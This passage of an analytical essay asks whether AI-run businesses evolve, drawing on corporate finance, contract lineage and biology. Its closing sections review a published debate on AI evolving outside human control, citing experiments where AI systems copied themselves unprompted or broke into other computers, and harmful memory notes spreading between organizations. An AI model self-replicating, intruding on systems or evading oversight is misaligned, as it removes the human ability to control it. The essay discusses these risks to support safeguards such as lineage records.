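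Both of Skyfall's published examples of Steve at work concern routines that changed. Steve tested several versions of its customer emails and rewrote its instructions to match the best ones. At one business, two agents kept handing a website update back to each other, and Steve changed its rules so that a coordinating agent now settles such disputes. These examples show that Steve can replace routines, but we don't know which of the old ones the contracts preserved.

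### Three results and no comparison

Monthly revenue at the first business grew by 127.7 percent. Revenue at the second was still 3 percent below its level at purchase, and Steve had run the third for only a week.

The first figure is impressive, but Skyfall AI gives no dollar amounts, and growth from $1,000 a month to $2,277 is the same percentage as growth from $100,000 to $227,700. Skyfall measured the growth over the last quarter and says Steve had run the business for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over.

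The second business may be a better result than it looks, because its revenue had been falling for five years. Skyfall says revenue has now stabilized and new customers are arriving. But the 3 percent figure alone can't confirm this. If Skyfall had owned the business for two and a half months, revenue that was still falling by 14 percent a year would be about 3 percent lower by now:

$$0.86^{2.5/12}\approx 0.97$$

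We need to know how the businesses would have done under their old owners, or under another buyer with the same money. Skyfall also chose the businesses, and it may have picked ones with obvious problems that any competent manager could fix. A better experiment would take 20 similar businesses, put Steve in charge of ten chosen at random, and leave the other ten alone. Skyfall plans to spend $2 million on five more startups, but founders apply to take part, so a larger group of purchases would still have no comparison group.

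Steve manages all three businesses, so the gap between the results of the two older ones probably comes from something else, such as their products, their customers or luck. It could also come from changes Steve made to itself at one business and not the other. Skyfall doesn't report whether a fix Steve makes at one business, like the rule about disputes, reaches the other two. If it does, the businesses share one lineage of tool code while each keeps its earlier contracts.

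### How long a firm's debt level lasts

A feature persists if the same organization still has it later, as when a business keeps a contract through a change of manager. A new organization inherits a feature only if it has that feature because somebody copied it from the old one. Researchers have measured both the persistence and the inheritance of capital structure, usually using leverage, a firm's debt as a share of its assets.

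Lemmon, Roberts and Zender (2008), in *Back to the Beginning*, used the 1965 to 2003 accounts of listed American nonfinancial companies. For each year, they sorted the companies into four equal groups by debt as a share of assets and followed each group for 20 years. The share fell from 55 percent to 35 percent in the group with the most debt and rose from 3 percent to 19 percent in the group with the least, which narrowed the gap from 52 points to 16.

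The remaining 16 points are more than we would expect if all firms were drifting toward one common level. When Lemmon and colleagues assumed a common level, they estimated that firms close about 13 percent of the distance to it each year. At that rate, the gap after 20 years would be

$$52\times0.87^{20}\approx 3\text{ points}$$

Instead, each firm seems to return to its own level of leverage. The identity of the firm explained 60 percent of the variation in leverage, whereas the usual factors, such as size, profitability and industry, explained 18 to 29 percent.

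The differences also appeared before companies went public. Among about 5,000 newly listed firms, those with unusually high debt after listing already had it the year before. The differences persisted even though a listing brings in new shareholders and changes who controls the firm. Private British firms showed a similar pattern between 1993 and 2002. The listings are the closest parallel to a business that keeps its obligations after Skyfall buys it, although a listing doesn't normally replace the manager.

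In *How Stable Are Corporate Capital Structures?*, DeAngelo and Roll (2011) disagree that leverage is stable. They tracked individual firms over longer periods, from 1950 to 2008. Of 2,751 industrial firms listed for at least 20 years, 69.5 percent had been in at least three of the four debt groups, and 30.4 percent had been in all four. Only 21.3 percent had kept their leverage within a five-point band for ten years or more, and most of those firms had very little debt.

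They also think the 60 percent figure is inflated. More than half of the firms in their data have nine or fewer years of accounts, and debt changes little over a few years, so the firm's identity appears to explain a great deal. For 24 large companies with 75 years of records, it explained 54 percent of the variation over 20 years but only 27 percent over the full period.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. If 60 of 100 heavily indebted firms still have above-average debt 20 years later, the group's average can stay high even though the other 40 have fallen to average or below. But DeAngelo and Roll's results make debt a poor candidate for preserving a firm's character, because it changes too often within the firm's life to work like a gene.

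### What a new company gets from its parent

Even if a firm's debt stayed perfectly stable, it could disappear with the firm. Researchers can look at spin-offs to see whether a new firm inherits its parent's capital structure. In a spin-off, a company turns a division into a separate company and gives the new shares to its shareholders. The parent decides how much debt the new company starts with, so it could easily reproduce its own capital structure.

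Parents don't seem to do this. Dittmar's *Capital Structure in Corporate Spin-Offs* (2004) found that the new companies had lower leverage than their parents and about the same leverage as comparable firms that had never been part of a larger company. Growth opportunities affected a new company's leverage most, and profitability had no effect. *Capital Structure Theories in US Corporate Divestitures* (2025) found that, after separating, both parents and new companies moved toward target levels of debt, and the new companies moved faster.

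A parent company causes the new company's capital structure, but that structure resembles those of other firms of the same kind more than it resembles the parent's. It therefore isn't a copy under Hodgson and Knudsen's conditions for replication.

Spin-offs may understate inheritance, since the new company is often in a different line of business from its parent. A second lamp shop would sell the same lamps as the first, and its owner might well borrow a similar amount. But the two shops could have similar debts because selling lamps takes a certain amount of stock, not because one copied the other. If the owner won a lottery, paid off the first shop's loan and then opened a second shop with the usual loan, the second shop would not have inherited its capital structure from the first.

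By contrast, if the system prompt forbids borrowing more than a quarter of the shop's assets, a copy of the prompt will contain the same rule, and the second shop's debts may resemble the first's. The written rule is then the replicator, and the debt is one of its effects.

### Merger agreements with ancestors

Contracts are also text, and lawyers copy much of it. Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns (2017), in *The Inefficient Evolution of Merger Agreements*, used software to compare the wording of thousands of agreements in which one American company bought another, and trace them to earlier deals. They found that lawyers tend to start from the agreement for a previous deal instead of a standard form, then rewrite much of it, often without changing what it means.

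The wording of agreements can reveal their ancestry. Suppose each new agreement keeps 80 percent of the wording of the one it was made from, and the changes are independent. If lawyers made B from A and C from B, then A and C share about 64 percent of their wording, since $0.8\times0.8=0.64$. If they made both B and C from A, then B and C share about 64 percent. The two least similar agreements are therefore at the ends of the chain, the third links them, and the dates show which came first.

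This works only if lawyers don't independently make the same changes, the way people adapting models on Hugging Face did. A new law could cause that in merger agreements by requiring every lawyer to add the same paragraph.

Pointless rewording helps to trace descent, just as an oddly worded Friday rule would, but it also makes fidelity look worse than it is. If each round keeps 80 percent of the wording, only about a third of the original remains after five rounds, yet the buyer might have the same rights as in the first deal. Finding out whether anything important has been lost requires checking what each clause makes the parties do.

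### A clause that nobody could explain

*The 3½ Minute Transaction*, by Mitu Gulati and Robert Scott (2013), examines a contract clause that survived largely because lawyers copied it. The pari passu clause (Latin for "with equal step") appears in bonds that governments sell to foreign investors and promises that the bond will rank equally with the government's other debts. When a company goes bankrupt, ranking determines who gets paid first, but a country can't be liquidated, so it was unclear what the promise meant in a government bond.

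In 2000 the hedge fund Elliott Associates gave it a meaning. Elliott had refused to join a deal that reduced Peru's debts, and argued that Peru could not pay the creditors who had accepted the deal without also paying Elliott its share. A court in Brussels agreed and blocked Peru's payments. Peru settled for more than $55 million on debt that Elliott had bought for about $11 million.

Governments and most of their lenders disliked this reading, and a few extra words in new bonds would have ruled it out. Gulati and Scott examined more than a thousand government debt contracts and interviewed hundreds of people in the business. The great majority of later contracts made almost no attempt to clarify the clause, and lawyers gave conflicting accounts of why it was there. Gulati and Scott blame the business model of large law firms, which depend on a high volume of deals and have little reason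 to spend time improving a standard text.

The clause also shows that a contract's role can change while its wording stays the same. Before the ruling, deleting the clause from a bond would probably not have changed what the government did, so by the substitution test it was an inert passenger. After the ruling, the same words could stop a country from paying its creditors. American courts applied a similar reading to Argentina in 2012. Two years later the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause that rules out this reading, and issuers widely adopted it.

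The wording has its own lineage, which runs mainly through law firms' files. Peru's lawyers, or its lenders' lawyers, took the clause from earlier deals for other borrowers, not from a parent country. A clause can therefore meet every condition for a replicator without being passed from an organization to its offspring.

### What the owner of the lamp shop can copy

The owner can copy a contract's wording but not the relationship between the parties. The owner can send the first shop's reimbursement agreement to a manufacturer in another country, but the promise exists only if that manufacturer signs it. Two shops can also have matching contracts without either having copied the other, for example if they borrow from a bank that puts the same condition in every loan.

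| Part of the lamp shop | What the second shop gets | Its role |
|---|---|---|
| **Refund terms for customers, written by the owner** | The same text | Replicator |
| **A clause in those terms that never comes into play** | The same text | Inert passenger |
| **The manufacturer's promise to reimburse** | The text, and the promise only if the manufacturer agrees | Replicator or part of the surroundings |
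| **The bank's standard loan condition** | The same condition, if it borrows from the same bank | Part of the surroundings |
| **Cash** | Whatever the owner can spare | Resource |

The third row depends on the owner's bargaining power. A chain of 200 shops could insist that each new supplier accept its terms, and its contracts would then be copied almost as reliably as its prompts, while a single lamp shop usually has to accept the supplier's terms. The owner can check this by renegotiating the first manufacturer's $40 limit and seeing whether the next manufacturer accepts the new figure.

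Cash differs from all of these because spending it in one shop leaves less for another. The owner can give the same prompt to ten shops, but $300 split ten ways leaves each with $30. A purchase like Skyfall's also transfers contracts and customers without copying them. The seller no longer has them, and the number of businesses stays the same.

Capital can still influence which shops have successors. Suppose two lamp shops each earn $30,000 a year, and opening another shop costs $15,000. The first shop's owner bought it with cash and can open two new shops a year. The second shop's owner borrowed to buy it, repays the bank $15,000 a year, and can open only one. If each owner copies the prompt into every new shop, the first shop's prompt spreads faster, even if the second's is just as good. An observer who counted copies a few years later could easily mistake this difference in debt for a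 difference in how well the prompts were written.

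## What follows when the parts have different lineages

A second lamp shop can take its prompt from the first shop, its model from an AI company and its money from a bank. The table shows how a new organization usually gets each part.

| Part | Who copies it | How often it changes | Does a new organization get it from a parent organization? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model weights** | The AI company, for all its customers | With each release | No, only the model's name in a settings file |
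| **System prompt** | The owner, often as part of a company template | Whenever somebody corrects a mistake | Yes, if the owner copies an existing organization |
| **Memory store** | Often nobody | Many times a day | Seldom, because template exports leave the notes out |
| **Tool code** | The owner or a software supplier | With each update | Yes, but competitors can get much of it from the same supplier |
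| **Contracts** | Lawyers and owners, who copy the wording | At each renegotiation | The wording, but not the other party's promise |
| **Capital structure** | Nobody | With each loan or repayment | No, its debts resemble those of similar firms |

Owners can change some of these answers. A firm that fine-tunes an open model can give its branches the fine-tuned model, and an owner can copy the notes along with the prompt. The more parts a new organization takes from one parent, the closer it comes to full joint inheritance.

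### Four firms over three generations

The second set of invented firms used to test inheritance shows how much joint inheritance can matter. The firms' monthly profits were $10,000 for model A with prompt 1 (A1), $30,000 for A2, $40,000 for B1 and $20,000 for B2.

Suppose the four types start with equal shares of the market. Each firm leaves copies in proportion to its profit, and the copies replace their parents. Then

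$$\text{new share}=\text{old share}\times\frac{\text{the type's profit}}{\text{mean profit}}$$

Under joint inheritance, a new firm takes both its model and its prompt from one parent. Mean profit starts at 25, so B1's share rises from 25 percent to $0.25\times40/25=40$ percent. A1, A2 and B2 now have 10, 30 and 20 percent, and mean profit is

$$0.1\times10+0.3\times30+0.4\times40+0.2\times20=30$$

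In the next generation B1's share is $0.4\times40/30$, or 53 percent, and mean profit is 33.3. B1 eventually takes the whole market, and every firm earns 40.

Now suppose each copy keeps its parent's prompt, but the owner picks the model by tossing a coin. Firms with prompt 1 earn 10 or 40, depending on the model, and firms with prompt 2 earn 30 or 20, so both groups average 25. Both prompts therefore leave the same number of copies, the coin splits those copies evenly between the two models, and the second generation has the same mix of firms as the first. Average profit never improves, even though prompts are copied perfectly and more profitable firms leave more copies.

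In an intermediate case, a new firm could take its model from one successful firm and its prompt from another, choosing each source in proportion to profit. Model B earns an average profit of 30 against model A's 20, so its share rises to 60 percent in the first generation, while the prompts still tie on average profit. Prompt 1 then becomes more profitable because more firms have model B, which suits it. The table gives B1's share of the market, with mean profit in brackets.

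| How a new firm gets its parts | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both from one parent** | 25% (25) | 40% (30) | 53% (33.3) | 64% (35.4) |
| **From two parents, chosen separately** | 25% (25) | 30% (26) | 37% (27.2) | 48% (29.1) |
| **Prompt from a parent, model at random** | 25% (25) | 25% (25) | 25% (25) | 25% (25) |

With two parents, the outcome can also depend on the starting mix. Suppose 90% of firms start with model A. Prompt 1 averages a profit of 13 and prompt 2 averages 29, so prompt 1 becomes rare before model B becomes common. Without prompt 1, model B has no advantage, and the market settles on A2 with a profit of 30. Under joint inheritance, B1 overtakes A2 in the eighth generation from the same start and eventually wins.

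### The Price equation in full

The simple form of the Price equation, which Yudkowsky applied to corporations, leaves out changes made in copying. The full equation includes them:

$$\bar w\,\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{cov}(w,z)+\operatorname{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here $w$ is the number of copies a firm leaves, $\bar w$ is the mean of $w$, and $z$ is a characteristic of the firm. $\Delta\bar z$ is the change in the population's average $z$, $\Delta z$ is the average difference in $z$ between a firm's copies and the firm itself, and $\operatorname{E}$ means the average over all firms. The first term on the right measures selection, and the second measures the change in $z$ that copying introduces.

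Let $z$ be 1 for a B1 firm and 0 for any other, so that $\bar z$ is B1's share. Profit can stand in for the number of copies, because the two are proportional. In the first generation the covariance is

$$\frac{40}{4}-25\times0.25=3.75$$

Under joint inheritance, copies match their parents, so the second term is zero. Dividing 3.75 by the mean profit of 25 gives 0.15, which is B1's rise from 25 to 40 percent.

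With the coin toss, the covariance is still 3.75. But half of B1's copies get model A, so for B1 firms $\Delta z=-0.5$. Half of A1's copies get model B, so for A1 firms $\Delta z=+0.5$. The second term is

$$\frac{40\times(-0.5)+10\times0.5}{4}=-3.75$$

The two terms cancel. Selection favours B1 as strongly as before, and copying breaks up B1 firms just as fast.

Selection builds up only what new organizations inherit. A part that is valuable by itself can spread by itself. In the first set of invented firms, prompt 2 added 20 with either model, so its share would rise from 50 to 70 percent in one generation even if every copy drew its model at random. When the value comes from a combination of parts, copies have to keep those parts together for it to spread. Real AI-run firms probably fall between these two cases, since the combination of parts explained only a small share of the variance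 in the skills experiment and in the Darwin Gödel Machine's tests on software bugs.

### No single family tree

When the parts come from different sources, each has its own lineage. The second lamp shop's prompt descends from the first shop's prompt. Its model may descend from an earlier model that the first shop never used, and its loan's wording may descend from agreements with other borrowers. A researcher who grouped shops by tool code would put the second shop with shops whose prompts are unrelated to its own, while grouping by prompt would put it with the first shop.

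Biologists have the same problem with bacteria, because bacteria pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes that bacteria evolve antibiotic resistance this way, without waiting for the right mutation, and that an AI system could likewise look for useful code and incorporate it.

If a shop takes six parts from six firms, it is unclear which of them is its parent. Godfrey-Smith has warned that "if there are too many parents there are no parents at all." *Darwinizing Gaia* (Doolittle 2025) discusses this problem for communities of many species and for the Gaia hypothesis, which treats the Earth and its living things as a self-regulating whole. The philosopher Elliott Sober had suggested that a community assembled from many older communities has many parents, as a child has two. Doolittle answers that a child resembles its two parents more than strangers,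 and that mixing takes many generations to erase the likeness. In a newly assembled community, the mixing can be complete in the first generation.

The lamp shop with six sources shares one part with each of them, and it may share as much with a random competitor that rents the same model. The shop therefore has no clear parent. Doolittle points out, however, that the problem of too many parents can disappear if we follow one trait at a time. The shop's refund policy, for example, may have exactly one parent.

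### Success credited to the wrong part

Joint inheritance keeps good combinations together, but it also makes it harder to see why they succeed. In the example above, model B's share of the market rises from 50 to 72 percent in three generations, even though switching to model B would cut the profit of a firm with prompt 2 from 30 to 20. An investor looking at market share might wrongly conclude that every firm should switch.

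Parts that do nothing can also become more common. Suppose only the first B1 firms had a green logo. After three generations, 64 percent of firms have a green logo, and the covariance between green logos and copies is as large as the covariance for B1. The Price equation only describes these statistical relationships, so it cannot distinguish a cause of success from something inherited along with it. To find out whether the logo matters, the owner has to change it and see whether profits change.

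Separate lineages make a different mistake likely, which is to credit a prompt for success that depended partly on which models were popular at the time. Suppose new firms inherit their prompts but rent whichever model is popular, and 60 percent of the market rents model A. Prompt 1 now averages 22 and prompt 2 averages 26, so prompt 2 looks better and spreads until every firm has it. If a price rise then pushed the market toward model B, so that only 40 percent rented model A, prompt 1 would average 28 and prompt 2 would average 24.

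### Parts that spread at the firm's expense

A part with its own route into new organizations can spread even if it harms the firms that have it. Suppose a note in the memory store makes agents generous with refunds, and shops with the note open a fraction $c$ fewer branches as a result. Agents in unrelated shops also copy the note from a public forum, which adds a fraction $g$ to the number of shops that have it. The note spreads if

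$$(1-c)+g>1,\quad\text{that is,}\quad g>c$$

With $c=0.1$ and $g=0.2$, every 100 shops with the note become 110 in the next generation and about 260 after ten, though each of them does worse than it would without the note. If branches could get the note only from their parent shop, $g$ would be zero, and the 100 shops would fall to about 35 after ten generations.

Biologists know this kind of conflict well from mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with most of its energy. Mitochondria descend from bacteria that came to live inside other cells, and they still have some of their own DNA. Most animals inherit mitochondria only from their mothers, so selection on mitochondrial DNA works through daughters. A mutation that harms only males can therefore persist, which biologists call the mother's curse.

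*A mitochondrial DNA hypomorph of cytochrome oxidase specifically impairs male fertility* reports that a variant of one mitochondrial gene in fruit flies damages male fertility in particular. The conflict can also arise within a single flowering plant. *Selfish genetic elements* explains that most flowering plants are both male and female but usually pass on their mitochondria only through the female side, so mitochondrial and nuclear genes conflict over how much the plant should invest in each sex.

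The evidence is mixed on whether the mother's curse is common. *Can paternal leakage maintain sexually antagonistic polymorphism in the cytoplasm?* lists several studies that looked for differences between the sexes and found none. One possible explanation is that nuclear genes evolve to compensate for the damage. Owners can compensate much faster, by deleting a harmful note as soon as they notice it.

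Mitochondria have lived inside cells for more than a billion years and can't live anywhere else, yet their interests can still conflict with their hosts' because they are inherited by a different route. We should expect the interests served by a model that works for thousands of firms to match any one firm's even less closely. The lamp shop's model bill is the AI company's revenue, so a model that uses twice as much computing to settle a refund may be better for the AI company than for the shop. Competition between AI companies limits this, and so does a shop owner who checks the bill.

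### Are a host and its microbes one unit?

An animal gets its gut microbes from many sources, just as a lamp shop gets its parts from many suppliers. Biologists disagree about whether a host and its microbes, together called a holobiont, form one unit of selection.

Hurst argues in *Extended genomes* (2017) that the answer depends largely on how the microbes reach the next generation. When a mother passes them directly to her young, a microbe does well only if its host does, and biologists can model it much like one of the host's genes. In one wild fruit fly species, about 40 percent of flies carry a bacterium that protects them from some parasitic wasps. If flies with the bacterium have more surviving young than flies without it, the bacterium becomes more common.

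A microbe that enters each host from outside gains nothing when its host has more offspring. It still benefits from its host's survival, but less so if microbes come and go during the host's life. Such microbes mostly evolve to outcompete one another, avoid the immune system and survive attacks by viruses. *Within-host microbial selection and multiple microbial generations* adds that microbes have shorter generations than their hosts and may therefore adapt faster.

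The notes in a memory store are in a similar position. Agents write and read them many times between one branch opening and the next, and only the notes that the search software retrieves matter. A note may persist because its wording matches many queries, whether or not it helps the shop.

Hurst also describes an indirect kind of heredity, in which parent and offspring have similar microbes even though none passed between them. Identical twins have more similar gut microbes than fraternal twins because their genes favour the same microbes. In the same way, two lamp shops that share a prompt and a model may write much the same notes about awkward customers. A researcher who found matching notes in both shops might wrongly conclude that the owner had copied the memory store.

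Moran and Sloan (2015), in *The Hologenome Concept*, warn against this kind of inference. They point out that showerheads have characteristic communities of microbes, although showerheads and microbes share no evolutionary history. A showerhead is simply a habitat that suits certain species.

Moran and Sloan accept that some partnerships are units of selection. Aphids live on plant sap, which lacks nutrients they need, and a bacterium called *Buchnera* makes those nutrients. Aphid mothers pass the bacterium directly to their offspring, and both partners have features that make sense only as adaptations for the pair. But Moran and Sloan think biologists should not assume without evidence that a host and its microbes are a unit of selection, because most animals and plants do not inherit most of their microbes. Someone who claims that a host and its microbes evolve as a unit also has to explain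 what stops selfish microbes from taking over.

In defense of the holobiont idea, *The hologenome concept of evolution after 10 years* argues that considerable evidence now supports selection on the holobiont as a whole, though it concedes that the transfer of microbes between generations is the most contentious part of the case. According to *Life as a Categorical Information-Handling System*, a model by Roughgarden shows that selection on holobionts is plausible even when microbes move between hosts in every generation. The result is similar for the invented firms with two parents. Their models and prompts come from different firms, but B1 still gains because successful firms are more often the source of both.

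That mechanism works only if successful firms affect what others adopt. It applies better to prompts in a public library than to a rented model, since one shop chain has little effect on how many firms rent the model.

The bobtail squid is Moran and Sloan's example of a host with a cooperative partner from outside. It takes in its glowing bacteria from the sea and has specific mechanisms for recognizing the right ones. An owner can similarly find the right model by testing. If every new firm tries both models with its prompt and keeps the better one, all firms with prompt 1 end up on model B and earn 40, and all firms with prompt 2 end up on model A and earn 30. Mean profit is 35 straight away, which joint inheritance takes three generations to reach. Testing can replace inheritance when there are only a few combinations to try, but not when there are 335 steps, as in the Mail Boxes Etc.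 plan.

An owner can also create joint inheritance by policy. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* argues that people and their AI devices could become a single evolving unit if parents copied the contents of their devices to their children's devices. This custom would keep the partners together without a built-in mechanism in either. A lamp-shop chain that always copies the whole folder, including the notes and model name, would have such a custom.

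### Four answers to the question of the replicator

One answer is that the replicator is the recipe, the written description from which someone could reassemble the organization, including its prompts, its skills, and the names and versions of its model and code. This answer does well in the calculation because a template that names model B beside prompt 1 keeps the best pair together, even though the owner has no copy of the weights. Brette and Chassagnon's business model is the same kind of answer.

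The recipe's weakness is that it names some ingredients, such as the model, without containing them. If the importer picks a different model, copying becomes the coin toss again, and if the AI company withdraws model B, an exact copy of the recipe describes a firm that nobody can build. Godfrey-Smith also objects to the idea that replicators "program" organisms, which is close to how Hodgson describes them. If replicators only have to pass on differences, as Godfrey-Smith holds, a template can be a replicator without containing everything that makes a firm work.

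Another answer is that there are several replicators. Under the right copying procedure, a prompt, a skill, a piece of code and a contract clause each pass the substitution test, and nothing in evolution limits this to one part. This answer suits an owner who wants to know which files to copy, but it can overcount. Godfrey-Smith imagines an organism whose DNA makes proteins and then breaks down, and the proteins then serve as the pattern for new DNA. He accepts both as replicators but notes that this counts one inherited variant twice.

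A lamp shop could work like that organism. Suppose the owner loses the first shop's prompt and asks an agent to write one for the second shop by studying a thousand past refunds. The $40 limit passes from the old prompt to the records and then to the new prompt, and an error in the prompt or the records could reach the next shop. Godfrey-Smith thinks that as such a chain gains steps and outside influences, it becomes harder to name any one thing as the replicator, until only the whole network can be said to pass on the variation.

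Doolittle's preferred answer starts from the routine itself. Microbe species vary between hosts and over a host's life, but the jobs they do for the host vary much less. In *It's the song, not the singer* (2016), Doolittle and Booth therefore propose treating the pattern of interaction as the unit of selection. The pattern leaves no offspring, but its existence creates conditions in which organisms that can perform its steps evolve and become numerous, and these organisms rebuild the pattern when conditions allow. Doolittle and Inkpen set out the theory most fully in 2018.

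Refunds fit this description quite well. Shops need refund clerks, so AI companies train models that can handle complaints, which makes it easy for the next shop to find a model for the job. The model may change every few months while the refund routine persists, because customers expect it and the manufacturer's agreement assumes it. The substitution test might even give the wrong result for a persistent routine. If the prompt, the refund function and the agreement all set the limit at $40, changing any one of them may have no effect, so a tester who changed one part at a time could conclude that none of them mattered.

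Critics doubt how much selection can achieve this way. Without repeated copying to produce new variants, as *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis* explains, selection can only sort the variation that exists at the start, and each loss leaves less to sort. Godfrey-Smith has called selection without reproduction "a pale analogue of the Darwinian process". *Function, chance and purpose in the biosphere* defends the idea, arguing that things may acquire changes during their lives that help them last, and that selection then explains why the survivors have those changes. A firm can acquire such changes when its owner edits the prompt or its agents write notes. But the theory gives an owner little help in opening a second shop, because it doesn't identify anything to copy.

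Godfrey-Smith's own answer is that evolution needs resemblance between parents and offspring but no replicator. The coin toss supports the first half of this. A parent's profit there doesn't predict its offspring's profit, so profits don't evolve even though the prompts are perfect replicators. Work on the origin of life supports the other half, that resemblance can exist without a replicator. Wilkins, Stanyon and Musgrave argue in *Selection without replicators* that cycles of chemical reactions underwent selection before genes existed, and that genes evolved out of that process.

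Godfrey-Smith suspects that true replicators may be rare in human culture, or "confined to unimportant phenomena involving photocopiers". His doubts apply less where an AI-run organization duplicates files, but they still apply when an agent paraphrases a prompt, or when a shop's conduct comes from a mixture of notes, ratings and habits in the model's weights.

The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. According to *Multilevel selection theory informs context-dependent mycorrhizal functioning*, Suárez and Lloyd separate three roles that people confuse when they argue about units of selection: the interactor, the replicator or anything else that passes on or rebuilds a trait, and whatever shows the resulting adaptation.

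### Who controls the copying

In 2026 PNAS published an exchange about whether AI systems might soon evolve outside human control. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standard of success and control reproduction, from an "ecosystem" scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and control erodes. They warn that selfish replication in open environments has reliably produced cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple digital systems.

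The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is still domesticated. His test, given in an article published by Human Progress, is whether people control reproduction. By this test, house cats are only partly domesticated. Boudry had developed the argument with Simon Friederich in *The Selfish Machine*. They agree with Müller and colleagues that AI systems reproducing without supervision could be very dangerous, but disagree about how near that is.

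Müller and colleagues objected that control is already dispersed. Anyone can download open model weights or agent templates, change them and pass them on, and the users who choose among the results want different things. In their words, "This looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that selection by thousands of breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers produced crop varieties and dog breeds through countless separate decisions, many unconscious. He thinks varied preferences make it less likely that one selfish type of AI will win everywhere.

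The answer differs from part to part.

- **Model weights** fit Boudry's description best when an AI company keeps them, since it alone decides which models have successors. Open weights have many breeders, and their family trees can move in directions nobody planned, as licences on Hugging Face did.
- **Prompts and templates** also have many breeders. An owner who copies a template for its impressive number of agents is choosing a trait, though perhaps not a useful one.
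- **Tool code** is a case on which the two sides disagree directly. Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step toward an ecosystem, while Boudry stresses that people set the benchmarks that decided which agents had offspring.
- **Memory** is the part over which people have the least control, because they often read none of the notes. A note usually still needs the owner's help to reach a new organization.
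- **Contracts** show that controlling the copying is a weak safeguard if nobody considers what the text does, as happened with the pari passu clause.
- **Capital** goes to firms that lenders and investors choose. They control which firms can afford to expand, but they mostly go by profit, so the market does much of the selecting.

The memory store can fairly be compared to a cat, since people feed it and decide where it lives but don't decide what goes on inside it. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) describes Continual Harness, in which an agent can revise its prompt, helper agents, skills and memory during a single run. If such changes reached other organizations automatically, Boudry's test would have a different result for all of these parts.

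Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding keeps AI safe. Farmers selected for milk or fur, which didn't affect their power over the animals, whereas developers select for intelligence, which human control depends on. Boudry counters that chess programs have become far stronger than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can't open accounts or send emails, so an agent that runs a shop is a harder test of his claim.

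In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry add that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, and that tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this in *What Does AI Want?* but notes that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about genes. Like a breeder, an owner who tests a new shop with 50 refund requests is judging it by its behaviour, and would probably miss a fault that appears once in 10,000 requests.

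The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve, but argue that it makes uncontrolled evolution possible. They want regulators to act before there is proof of harm. Boudry objects that caution can also do harm, citing countries that suspended a COVID vaccine over blood clots, although COVID caused far more clots than the vaccine did.

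Boudry cites the researcher Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures" and not on whole systems that struggle to survive. This fits an AI-run organization whose parts come from six sources. No whole firm persists through the generations, so selection has little chance to make firms better at preserving themselves. But the separate lineages also let a harmful note spread whenever $g$ exceeds $c$, and an owner who worries only about a runaway firm could overlook a part that spreads this way.

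The trade-off reverses when the parts are inherited together. A chain that kept its own open weights and copied its code, prompts and notes together would be good at accumulating improvements. It would also be the kind of organization most worth watching if agents could open branches by themselves. Every branch would still need a bank account, suppliers and somewhere to run, so a person who controlled any one of these could stop the growth. Paperclip's administrator check on new companies is a control of this kind.

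Both sides would keep gates like this. Müller and colleagues propose controls on replication, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact systems to keep lineage records for prompts, memory states, tool libraries, model merges and settings, and to bar systems from deploying themselves unsupervised. The records would help even a chain of lamp shops. If an agent in the twelfth shop wrote a bad refund note in March, the owner could look up which later shops received it and delete it there, without touching the prompts that came from somewhere else.
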